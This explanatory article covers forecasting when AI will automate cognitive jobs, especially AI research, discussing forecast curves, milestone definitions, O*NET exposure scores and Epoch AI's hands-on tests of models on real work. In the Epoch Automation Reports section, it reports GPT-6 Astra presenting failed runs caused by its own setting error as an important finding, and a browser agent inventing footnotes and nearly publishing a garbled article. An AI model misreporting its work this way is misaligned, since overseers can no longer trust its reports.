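# Forecasting when a cognitive job will be automated, with research work as the main case

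## What a forecast of job automation states

A forecast of job automation predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, or will actually do, work that employers now pay people to do. Cognitive jobs produce information, such as a legal opinion, a computer program, or an experiment and its write-up. In surveys, experts are asked about all occupations at once. Some people who build or study AI also publish own-job forecasts, which predict when AI will be able to do the forecaster's own job. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, attempted such a forecast in the organisation's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

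AI research and development (AI R&D), the research and engineering that companies do to make new AI systems, attracts the most attention. An AI that could do this work would help develop better AI faster, so other jobs might be automated sooner.

Whether two forecasts agree depends on which event each forecaster has in mind and how probable the forecaster thinks it is by the year named. Forecasts can therefore disagree even if they name the same year, or be compatible even if they name years a decade apart.

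### Tasks, jobs and four events

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable product, such as drafting a report or monitoring a training run (the long computation in which an AI model learns from data). A job is the changing set of tasks and responsibilities for which an employer pays one worker. AI is one reason the set changes, because when a machine takes over one task, the worker usually spends the time on something else. Ho warns that people who reduce a job to "just doing Y", and then predict when AI can do Y, will tend to expect the job to be automated too early.

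Four events often share a single date in public discussion:

1. AI can do a given task to the required standard.
2. AI can do the whole job, including whatever work is left over or newly created once it has taken the obvious tasks.
3. Employers use AI for the job in place of people.
4. People lose the job.

The first two concern feasibility, meaning what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The third concerns adoption, which usually lags behind feasibility, although an employer may adopt early and accept worse work at a lower price. The fourth also depends on other factors, such as how much more of the product customers want once it becomes cheap.

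Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) estimates separately when AI will be able to do jobs and when it will actually do them. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of such jobs the diffusion gap, and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He expects a delay because companies have to release the AI and adapt it to particular uses, and regulators may obstruct its use. He notes that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from invaluable to ubiquitous at work. Adding his two median estimates gives a date around 2044 for AI doing half of these jobs, ten years after his date for ability, though this is only approximate because medians do not strictly add up.

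Use does not automatically lead to job loss either. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Elsewhere he cites programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, and those companies still need software engineers. This evidence covers one occupation over about a year, so it cannot settle what happens later, but it shows that the first event can be nearly complete without the fourth occurring.

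### Reading the curve

Nobody knows when any of these events will happen, so a careful forecast spreads its probability over many years. If T is the unknown date of an event, the forecast is a curve, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), which gives the probability that the event will have happened by date t. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100%, because the forecaster may think the event might never happen.

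Alexander's forecast of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs gives three points on such a curve: 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The 50% point is the median date. Alexander's median of 2034 means he thinks such AI is as likely to arrive later as by then, not that he expects it in that year. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives after 2045.

A 10% date is the date by which the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of automation. It is useful to someone who has to prepare for an early arrival. If the date passes without automation, that does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance. The gap between the 10% date and the median shows how unsure the forecaster is about the timing. For one of Ho's tasks, rebuilding a complicated website, the two dates are only about a year apart.

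A forecaster's median can move five years later without any change in his view, because time has passed without the event. Suppose that 2027 ends without the event and Alexander has learned nothing else. He drops the 25% he had placed on the years through 2027 and scales up the remaining 75% to total 100%. His chance of the event by 2034 falls from 50% to (50 − 25) / 75, or about 33%. If we draw a straight line between the points on his curve for 2034 and 2045, his median moves from 2034 to about 2039 or 2040.

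Forecasters also publish probabilities for particular dates without giving a median. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). His median therefore falls before the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from about 15%, in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). The two forecasts for the end of 2028 are only roughly comparable, because the events are similar but not the same.

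A forecaster can be asked for the same curve as a probability for a given year or as a year for a given probability. In practice, people's answers to the two questions imply very different curves, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes of a 2023 expert survey.

### Why a bare year cannot be scored

A year on its own might be a median, a 10% date, the single most likely year or the setting of a story, and readers easily confuse these. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario of rapid AI progress, to prevent misunderstandings. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year tends to come before the median because a forecast of this kind cannot extend into the past but can stretch far into the future.

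Suppose someone says that AI will do their job by 2030, and the job is still intact in 2031. If they meant a probability of 95%, the forecast was badly wrong. If they meant 30%, the more likely outcome occurred. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasting errors, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It can't be calculated for a forecast that gives no probability. Here the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90, for the 95% forecast and 0.30², or 0.09, for the 30% forecast.

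A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, which can be judged only over many predictions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. If her probabilities were good, about four of the first five and one of the second five should come true. She reviewed the list in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026). AI had already played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old, and it was clearly far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. But she could not decide whether AI could plan a child's birthday party. AI agents might manage it from start to finish if somebody took more trouble over the set-up and spent more on computation than a party would justify, and she had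 not specified exactly how much of either was allowed. To be scored, a forecast therefore needs a date, a probability and an event that other people could recognise.

Some forecasts are also conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments or companies do slow it substantially, the forecast no longer applies and cannot be counted as wrong.

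### How the definition moves the date

In her January predictions in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defined full automation of AI R&D. By her definition, AI has fully automated the work if the leading AI company's progress on the relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) would slow by less than 25% if it dismissed all its researchers and engineers. She gave this a 10% chance of being true by the end of 2026.

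Cotra calls the 25% figure arbitrary, and in April she examined the effect of changing it. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) argues that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". She marks three points along the scale, and the table lists them beside her original test.

| Milestone in AI research | What happens if all the people leave | Cotra's rough timing, as of April 2026 |
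|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Progress collapses but does not quite stop | Within a couple of years, perhaps already |
| Parity | Progress slows, but by less than if the AI systems went instead | A couple of years after adequacy |
| Full automation (her January test) | Progress slows by less than 25% | No separate date; somewhat beyond parity |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up | Within a year after parity |

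Her dates, which she completes in the full post on Planned Obsolescence, support the claim. She puts adequacy about two years after April 2026, parity about four and supremacy about five, so one person with one view of AI progress can give medians that differ by a factor of two or more. The difference would be proportionally small for someone who expected adequacy in 30 years and parity two years later.

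Cotra's test measures the output of a whole research staff, so AI could pass it while being worse than people at parts of the work. In January she pictured human researchers still setting broad goals for thousands of AI agents, but in March, again on Planned Obsolescence, she described the same 10% event as one with "no humans necessary". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a task-by-task definition, under which AI must be able to do all the tasks involved and replace any remote R&D worker. Lifland and colleagues place their milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This is close to Cotra's parity, but it compares AI with a stronger human team.

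No company will run the dismissal test, so whether AI has passed will have to be estimated. Cotra makes this point about adequacy, since nobody would hand research over to machines that could barely keep it going, and it applies to the 25% threshold too. Companies can more easily measure how much AI speeds up their staff, but that is a different quantity. Cotra compares this to farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines and by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm on their own. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded in November from a METR investigation that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A company in that position would lose about half its pace if it gave up AI,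 but how much it would lose without its researchers is still unknown.

Some forecasts of automation predict much weaker events than Cotra's. Ho predicted when AI would complete one named task on its first try, with a product good enough that Ho would choose to use it. For the task of writing an article, the "first try" included two rounds of comments from colleagues. An event like this can happen years before AI can do the job, and Ho expected that it would.

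The most demanding events are those in which AI does all cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Large expert surveys use comparably demanding milestones, called high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor. Cotra describes an AI that outdoes the world's leading expert in every domain while using similar time and money. She gave it a 5% probability by the end of 2026, and gave full automation of AI R&D 10%. Readers can check the order of such numbers, because an event that cannot happen without a weaker one can't be more probable than the weaker one by any date. A forecaster who gives the stronger event a higher probability has changed definitions between the two forecasts.

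People do change their definitions, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in February 2026, Cotra described a panel whose moderator had defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in an extreme way, as AI able to do everything that the best human experts can. Panellists expected AGI within five years, but also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. They could have defended both forecasts by distinguishing what AI can do from how widely it is used. When Cotra pressed them, some instead switched to a weaker definition of AGI and said that it more or less existed already.

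### From a definition to a date

Ho's procedure for other workers is to choose three tasks they do regularly, have AI attempt them, record where it fails, and predict when it will stop failing. That covers the middle of a full forecast of job automation, which has six steps:

1. **Define the event.** Say which of the four events the date is for, what standard the work must meet, how much money and human help the AI may use, and who decides whether it has succeeded.
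2. **List the tasks.** Break the job into pieces that someone could hand to an AI, and note the responsibilities that do not fit into any piece.
3. **Test.** Give the tasks to current AI systems. The result depends partly on the tester, since some people get much more out of the same system than others.
4. **Extrapolate.** Use the rate of past improvement to turn today's failures into a curve for each task.
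5. **Combine.** Work out a curve for the whole job from the curves for its tasks. AI cannot do the job before it can do the slowest task that the job really requires, and that task may not be on the list. If the event is adoption or job loss, add the further delay.
6. **Correct for the forecaster.** Someone who predicts the end of their own job knows the work better than any outsider, but also has a stake in the answer and may be a poor judge of which parts of it are hard for a machine.

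## Listing a job's tasks and scoring how automatable they are

A forecaster who wants to break a job into tasks can start from the Occupational Information Network (O∗NET), a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O∗NET OnLine's *O∗NET Overview* lists 1,016 occupations in the database, with detailed data on 923 of them, and more than 19,000 task statements. Automation researchers rely on it heavily. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O∗NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work for the O∗NET programme, and 16 of them used O∗NET data.

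Many of these studies produce an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. These scores don't predict job losses, though newspapers often report them as if they did.

### Building an exposure score

The usual method has three steps: rate each task for what AI could do with it, give each task a weight, and take the weighted average. If task i has the rating rᵢ, between 0 and 1, and the weight wᵢ, then

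score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The automatability ratings come from people or, increasingly, from AI models. The task weights usually come from O∗NET, whose *Task Ratings* gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 894 occupations. O∗NET also divides tasks into core and supplemental. According to its *Task Statements*, a task is supplemental if its relevance is below 67% or its average importance is below 3 on a five-point scale.

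The table scores an invented policy analyst job with five tasks. Core tasks count double. A task scores 1 if AI alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if AI could do so only with software that someone would have to build, and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Type | Weight | Invented rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports | Core | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Analyse survey data | Core | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
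| Agree the research question with clients | Core | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Format references | Supplemental | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Train new staff | Supplemental | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | | 4 |

The score is 4/8, or 50%, but it depends a good deal on the weights. If the analyst spends 20% of her hours on drafting, 20% on data, 40% with clients, 5% on references and 15% on training, weighting the tasks by hours lowers the score to 35%.

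Neither number is the share of the job that AI could take over. The three tasks with a rating above zero fill 45% of the analyst's hours. If AI exactly halved the time those tasks take, the job would still need 77.5% of its current hours.

### Three well-known estimates

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the most famous figure in this field, before today's AI existed. It estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about, drawing on a workshop at Oxford. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

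Frey and Osborne then took nine O∗NET variables for abilities that were hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and fitted a statistical model to predict the labels from them. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation, and they counted any occupation above 0.7 as high risk. The 47% figure is the share of workers in those occupations. They described these occupations as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to forecast how many people each would employ.

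Frey and Osborne checked the model by fitting it to half of the 70 labels and testing it on the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But this score only measures how well the model matched their own opinions, since nobody had yet automated the jobs. The model's results also differed from some of the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, while the model gave them a 94% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne meant the model to correct mistaken labels, but their method cannot show whether the label or the model was wrong.

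Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole occupations. They combined Frey and Osborne's scores with an international survey that asks individual workers what they do, so two people with the same job title could get different results. They found that 9% of US jobs were automatable, which was also the average across 21 countries. The figure ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Even in occupations Frey and Osborne had put at high risk, many workers did tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

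Both teams drew on the same opinions about what machines could do, so the drop from 47% to 9% comes from how they described the jobs. It shows how much the estimate depends on the task list. Arntz and colleagues added that even the 9% was not a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers move to other tasks, and new technology also creates jobs.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, prompted a new round of estimates. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) assessed whether an LLM could cut the time needed for each of 19,265 O∗NET tasks by at least half without loss of quality. Both human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored the tasks. The analyst example above uses the study's main measure, which gives half credit for tasks that need extra software.

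In Eloundou and colleagues' main estimate, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how they counted software that did not yet exist. When they counted only what an LLM could do by itself, 3% of workers were in occupations with more than half of tasks exposed, based on human ratings. When they gave full credit for software and other kinds of generative AI, the figure rose to as much as 49%.

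With full credit, the human raters also scored mathematicians and tax preparers at 100%. Eloundou and colleagues explained that such a score means AI could save a lot of time on the tasks, and does not imply that AI could do them unaided. They did not predict when any of this would happen.

### What happened to the jobs

Frey and Osborne's scores are old enough to compare with what has happened since. After six years, the economists Coelli and Borland (2019) judged that the predictions had been "anything but accurate". *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), extended the comparison to the end of 2021. It found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its job losses, so the scores account for about 7% of the variation (0.26 squared). Employment grew by 16.4%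 from 2013 among insurance underwriters, which ITIF describes as the occupation at highest risk, and fell by 8.9% among recreational therapists, the occupation at lowest risk.

Risk scores do slightly better in data from many countries. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* reports that over roughly a decade employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. Employment rose in every country, and it rose more in those that had faced higher risk in 2012. The scores seem to help somewhat in predicting which occupations will grow more slowly, but very little in predicting whether they will shrink. Even the slower growth is hard to attribute to AI, since ordinary software and industrial robots were changing the same jobs.

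Epoch AI reviewed studies up to 2023 that tried to isolate AI's effect. Across the whole economy, broad measures of automation risk were linked to weaker hiring, but measures focused on AI showed no such link. Job advertisements gave clearer evidence within companies. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that companies whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed jobs. The result held for three measures of exposure, though less firmly for one. All of this evidence concerns AI from before ChatGPT.

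The ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* also fit all the experiments with actual users that Epoch AI examined. In these case studies, which covered customer support, translation, programming and management consulting, AI made workers more productive. This is an easy test to pass, because researchers tend to run such experiments where they expect AI to help. A single score for an occupation can also combine tasks on which AI has opposite effects. In the consulting study, consultants who used GPT-4 to develop new products worked 25% faster and produced better work, but on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be hard for AI, the rate of correct answers fell by 19%.

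Some newer indices replace raters' guesses with records of AI use. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, calculated what fraction of each occupation's O∗NET tasks appeared in conversations with the company's model Claude. Putka and colleagues value such evidence of real behaviour, but caution that chat applications are only a small part of how AI can be used in a workplace. A task may also be missing from the records because nobody has tried using AI for it.

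### How far the measures agree

Epoch AI compared several methods of scoring jobs' exposure and found "remarkably little agreement", which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. Among the measures designed for AI, the two that agreed most were those of Edward Felten and colleagues, who linked progress on AI benchmarks to the human abilities each occupation needs, and Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had people rate work activities against a 23-item questionnaire. Each explained only 8% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. Knowing an occupation's score on one measure therefore reduces the typical error in guessing its score on the other by only about 4%. The other AI measures, such as Michael Webb's comparison of task descriptions with patents, were uncorrelated.

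*GPTs are GPTs* had no public data at the time, so Epoch AI could not include it, but some of its results conflict with earlier ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues placed animal scientists among the occupations least suited to machine learning, while the human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* put them among the five most exposed.

The methods may be measuring different aspects of exposure, or some may be wrong. Epoch AI notes that we can't tell which explanation is right without data on which tasks AI has actually automated. Until that data exists, a job's score on any single index depends as much on the method as on the job.

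Raters also disagree when they use the same method. On the main measure in *GPTs are GPTs*, GPT-4 and the human raters gave the same answer for 66% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. On the strictest measure, which counts only what an LLM can do by itself, they agreed on 81% of tasks, but the correlation was just 0.22. Both rated only about 15% of tasks as exposed, so random labels at that rate would have agreed on about 75%. GPT-4's own answers also changed when the researchers reworded the instructions, matching on only 76% of tasks on the main measure.

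### A task list for AI research

O∗NET is least helpful for the work that AI forecasters most want to track. The closest match to a researcher at a leading AI company is an occupation of 40,300 people, for which O∗NET OnLine's *Computer and Information Research Scientists* lists 15 tasks. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost everything an AI engineer does, so two people could watch the same AI at work and disagree completely about whether it can do the task. The list doesn't explicitly include training a model or running an experiment, and several tasks, such as adjusting budgets and directing daily operations, seem to belong to a department head.

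In June 2026 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a replacement in Epoch AI's *Toward an O∗NET for AI R&D* (2026). From earlier studies and their own brainstorming, they listed over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the cycle of research at a leading AI company. Each category has its own inputs and outputs. The one called Run, for example, might start from a benchmark with its supporting software and end with a set of results. It has three parts:

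- **Monitoring runs:** watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems and getting the run back on course.
- **Hardware infrastructure operations:** keeping large clusters of computers healthy, busy and quick to recover.
- **Inference reliability engineering:** keeping the service that runs finished models for users stable and fast.

The list splits a task wherever AI might plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. The divisions are especially fine where a task calls for research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree most about whether AI has it. An alternative was to arrange the list by the stages of building a model, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

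They then gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5, according to how much they thought current AI automates it.

| Level | Epoch AI's label | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Is occasionally convenient, for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up | The same work as before, in the same way |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task to a meaningful degree | Mostly drive the work, and review everything |
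| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and stitch the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

This scale is more informative to a forecaster than an exposure score because it separates helping with a task from taking it over. Anthropic has since built an index on it. But the levels describe how people and AI share the work at present, so a low level could mean that AI can't do more or that nobody has let it do more yet. The levels are also ranked but not evenly spaced, which makes averages hard to interpret. Suppose one job has four tasks at level 3, and another has two at level 5 and two at level 1. Both average 3, but AI has taken over two tasks in the second job and none in the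 first. The average also hides bottlenecks, the parts of a job that still need a person and so hold back the rest.

### Why a score gives no date

An exposure score doesn't indicate when a job will be automated. The analyst's 50% describes one moment, and it would be the same whether AI was about to master the client meetings or never would. Frey and Osborne suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-risk occupations automated first, but the growth in insurance underwriting shows how wrong that timeline can be. Of the methods Epoch AI reviewed, only surveys that ask experts for a year, or for a percentage by a given year, produce dates.

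If the same people rated the same list every six months, a forecaster could see how fast tasks were moving up the levels and extend the trend. Epoch AI hopes an improved version of its list will serve this purpose. The forecaster would still need to know which tasks matter for the event being forecast, and what level they must reach.

The raters would be a source of error too. Putka and colleagues point out that a good rating requires knowledge of both the job and AI, and that few people have both. Averaging many ratings cancels out individual errors, but not those caused by a gap in knowledge that all the raters share. *GPTs are GPTs* used its researchers and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI as human raters, and acknowledges that they may have misjudged unfamiliar occupations. Putka and colleagues propose using several LLMs instead, since one model can draw on knowledge of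 both the job and AI. That would be cheaper for hundreds of occupations, but the LLMs could also share gaps in knowledge, including about their own abilities.

Task lists can also be out of date. O∗NET publishes a new release every quarter, but Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O∗NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, note that its occupational data change infrequently. A programmer's task list from 2020 would not have included checking code written by AI agents. Some of what makes a worker valuable may never appear on a list. Psychologists who study work distinguish task performance from contextual performance, meaning behaviour that keeps an organisation running, such as helping colleagues. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect contextual performance much less, and suspect that studies which look only at tasks have overstated how much of a job AI can automate.

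Missing tasks of this kind make a forecast too early, while listed tasks that AI makes unnecessary make it too late. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for one another, but Epoch AI observes that AI systems might not need to if they have other ways to communicate. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. It could then automate the field while some of the sixty-odd tasks were still at level 0, because nobody needed them any more.

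## Testing AI on one's own work

Exposure scores depend on someone's opinion of what AI can do. Workers can get more direct evidence by giving AI a few tasks from their own job and examining the results. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried this with three tasks, got nothing he could use, and estimated when AI would succeed at each. In October his colleagues published a larger and stricter version of the test.

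### Why Ho distrusted benchmarks

Ho's main example of a disappointing benchmark is GDPval, which OpenAI built to measure how well AI does realistic tasks from many US occupations. It has 1,320 tasks, and an expert needs about seven hours for each. Ho calculates that paying experts $75 an hour to do every task once would cost about $700,000, and he thinks the whole project probably cost millions.

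Soon after GDPval came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human experts on it, and Ho thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's effect on the economy remained small, and Ho concluded that the benchmark was not working as an early sign of automation. His explanation is that researchers want tests they can run quickly, often and automatically, so they choose tidy tasks with a clear end, while much office work is messier.

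The small economic effect is weaker evidence against GDPval than Ho suggests, since slow adoption could also explain it. But his point about tidy tasks doesn't depend on the economic data, and his colleagues Florian Brand and Greg Burnham agree with it. They expect scores on benchmarks like GDPval to rise along with AI's economic usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation, according to the summary of their February 2026 report on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

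Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give two other reasons why benchmark scores can mislead. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new AI models from older ones, not to compare AI with people. Developers also sometimes train a model specifically to score well on a benchmark.

OpenAI has since made a harder version for internal use. GDPval v2 tests longer assignments, using projects from consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous Astra model. The longer assignments partly address Ho's objection, but a project that comes with a complete brief is still tidier than most jobs.

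### Ho's three tasks

Ho chose tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, most of them his own. He wanted them to be important to his job and fairly hard for AI, and to cover different AI weaknesses, such as long projects and matters of taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each to see what AI could do for him in the time he would normally give it.

**Rebuilding a website.** Epoch AI had published GATE, an economic model of AI automation with more than forty parameters, and a website where visitors can change the parameters and see graphs of the results. Ho asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a copy that was just as good. He supplied the research paper, the original web page, descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter. Only a handful of people outside Epoch AI had seen the code, so it was unlikely to be in Claude Code's training data.

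Claude Code soon produced a site that worked and looked good. But many of the site's predictions were far from GATE's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing different settings. Its economic growth figures were much too low. Ho remarks that most economists would probably find them more plausible than GATE's, so a tester who didn't know GATE might have accepted the site.

He guessed the task would take a person who knew the paper several days. He expected AI to manage tasks of about one day by the end of 2026, based on the trend in time horizons (the length of task that AI completes half the time). He therefore thought success by then was possible but unlikely.

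Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He gave it the idea, the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, along with links to recent articles as examples of style. He told it not to look at any other articles, so that it would not find his own version.

The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and left out some of the survey's questions. It also explained the results with claims the data didn't support. Ho's colleagues normally comment on his drafts, so he gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. Claude added the graphs and links but made new mistakes, such as putting text in the wrong part of a graph. The final article was readable, but it had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started over.

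Ho knew of no trend he could extend for this task, so he weighed arguments instead. AI's writing had improved a great deal, and he expected rapid progress in data analysis and graphs, where Claude had some of its worst problems. But AI companies earn more from programming than from writing. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Good writing is also hard to measure, and so hard to train for. He found the arguments for slower progress more convincing.

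**Publishing an article.** Epoch AI publishes its articles on its own website and on Substack, a newsletter service. Moving a finished article from Google Docs to both takes Ho about two hours of dull work. For the website, he creates a file with the right labels, formats the tables and attaches the images. For Substack, which doesn't support tables, he pastes in pictures of them and adds the footnotes by hand.

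Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text. It copied one block at a time, and after a restart it began reading the article from screenshots. Ho gave up on Claude and tried ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. Atlas moved the main text to Substack, but it invented the footnotes, left some out and did not use Substack's footnote tool. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

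The table gives Ho's forecasts of when AI will produce something he would use on its first try.

| Task | AI he tried | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | Claude Code | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two sites | Claude in a browser, then ChatGPT Atlas | 10%, though very slowly | Mid-2028 |

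The article has the latest predicted automation date, although Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website. He connects this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. A worker who ranks tasks by how hard they feel may therefore get the order of automation wrong.

Ho also defines the article task inconsistently. In the table, he gives a 5% chance that he would want to use AI's article, but in his discussion he gives the same 5% to AI being better than he is at writing such articles. These are different events, because he might want to use a slightly worse article if it saved him several days.

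### How to repeat the test

Ho would like economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to test AI on their own work in the same way. His instructions are short, but his own test shows how to carry them out:

1. Choose three tasks that you do regularly, preferably ones that take up much of your time. If you have already done a task yourself, you will have a finished product to compare with AI's.
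2. Decide what would count as success before you start. Ho asked whether he would use the result in practice.
3. Give AI the materials that a colleague would need, but keep your finished version out of its reach.
4. Let AI attempt each task for 30 to 60 minutes. Settle in advance how much feedback you will give, and keep watch if it could send, publish or delete something.
5. Write down how far it got and what stopped it, such as missing background knowledge, wrong figures or trouble with a website.
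6. For each task, estimate the chance that AI will succeed by a date in the near future, and the date by which you think it has an even chance.
7. Try the same tasks again at regular intervals, with the best AI available at the time.

The test costs almost nothing, but it shows only what AI can do for one person with limited patience, not for an expert user such as Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Three tasks are also a small sample of any job, a single attempt can fail through bad luck, and the tester usually judges the results.

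### The Epoch Automation Reports

Hong and colleagues expanded Ho's test into a project called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the set-up of the October round. Six leading AI models attempted 11 tasks in five areas of Epoch AI's work:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

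Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Staff then graded the results by hand against a rubric of the requirements they would expect a colleague's work to meet.

This design removes some of the weaknesses of Ho's test. All six models were given the same tasks, and a written rubric leaves less room for the grader's mood to affect the scores. The test was also stricter than Ho had been with the article, since the models got no comments on their drafts. But Epoch AI still chose the tasks, wrote the standard and did the grading.

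Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Models did best on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or work out a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong and colleagues describe an error of judgement by GPT-6 Astra in a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which was a false result however good the code was. In a design task, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered graphic despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a simple, clear one.

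Epoch AI repeated the evaluation in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 in October. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October.

Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly equal scores at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their 17-point difference on office work is better evidence for Ho's doubts about benchmarks than the slow response of the economy, because slow adoption can't explain the difference.

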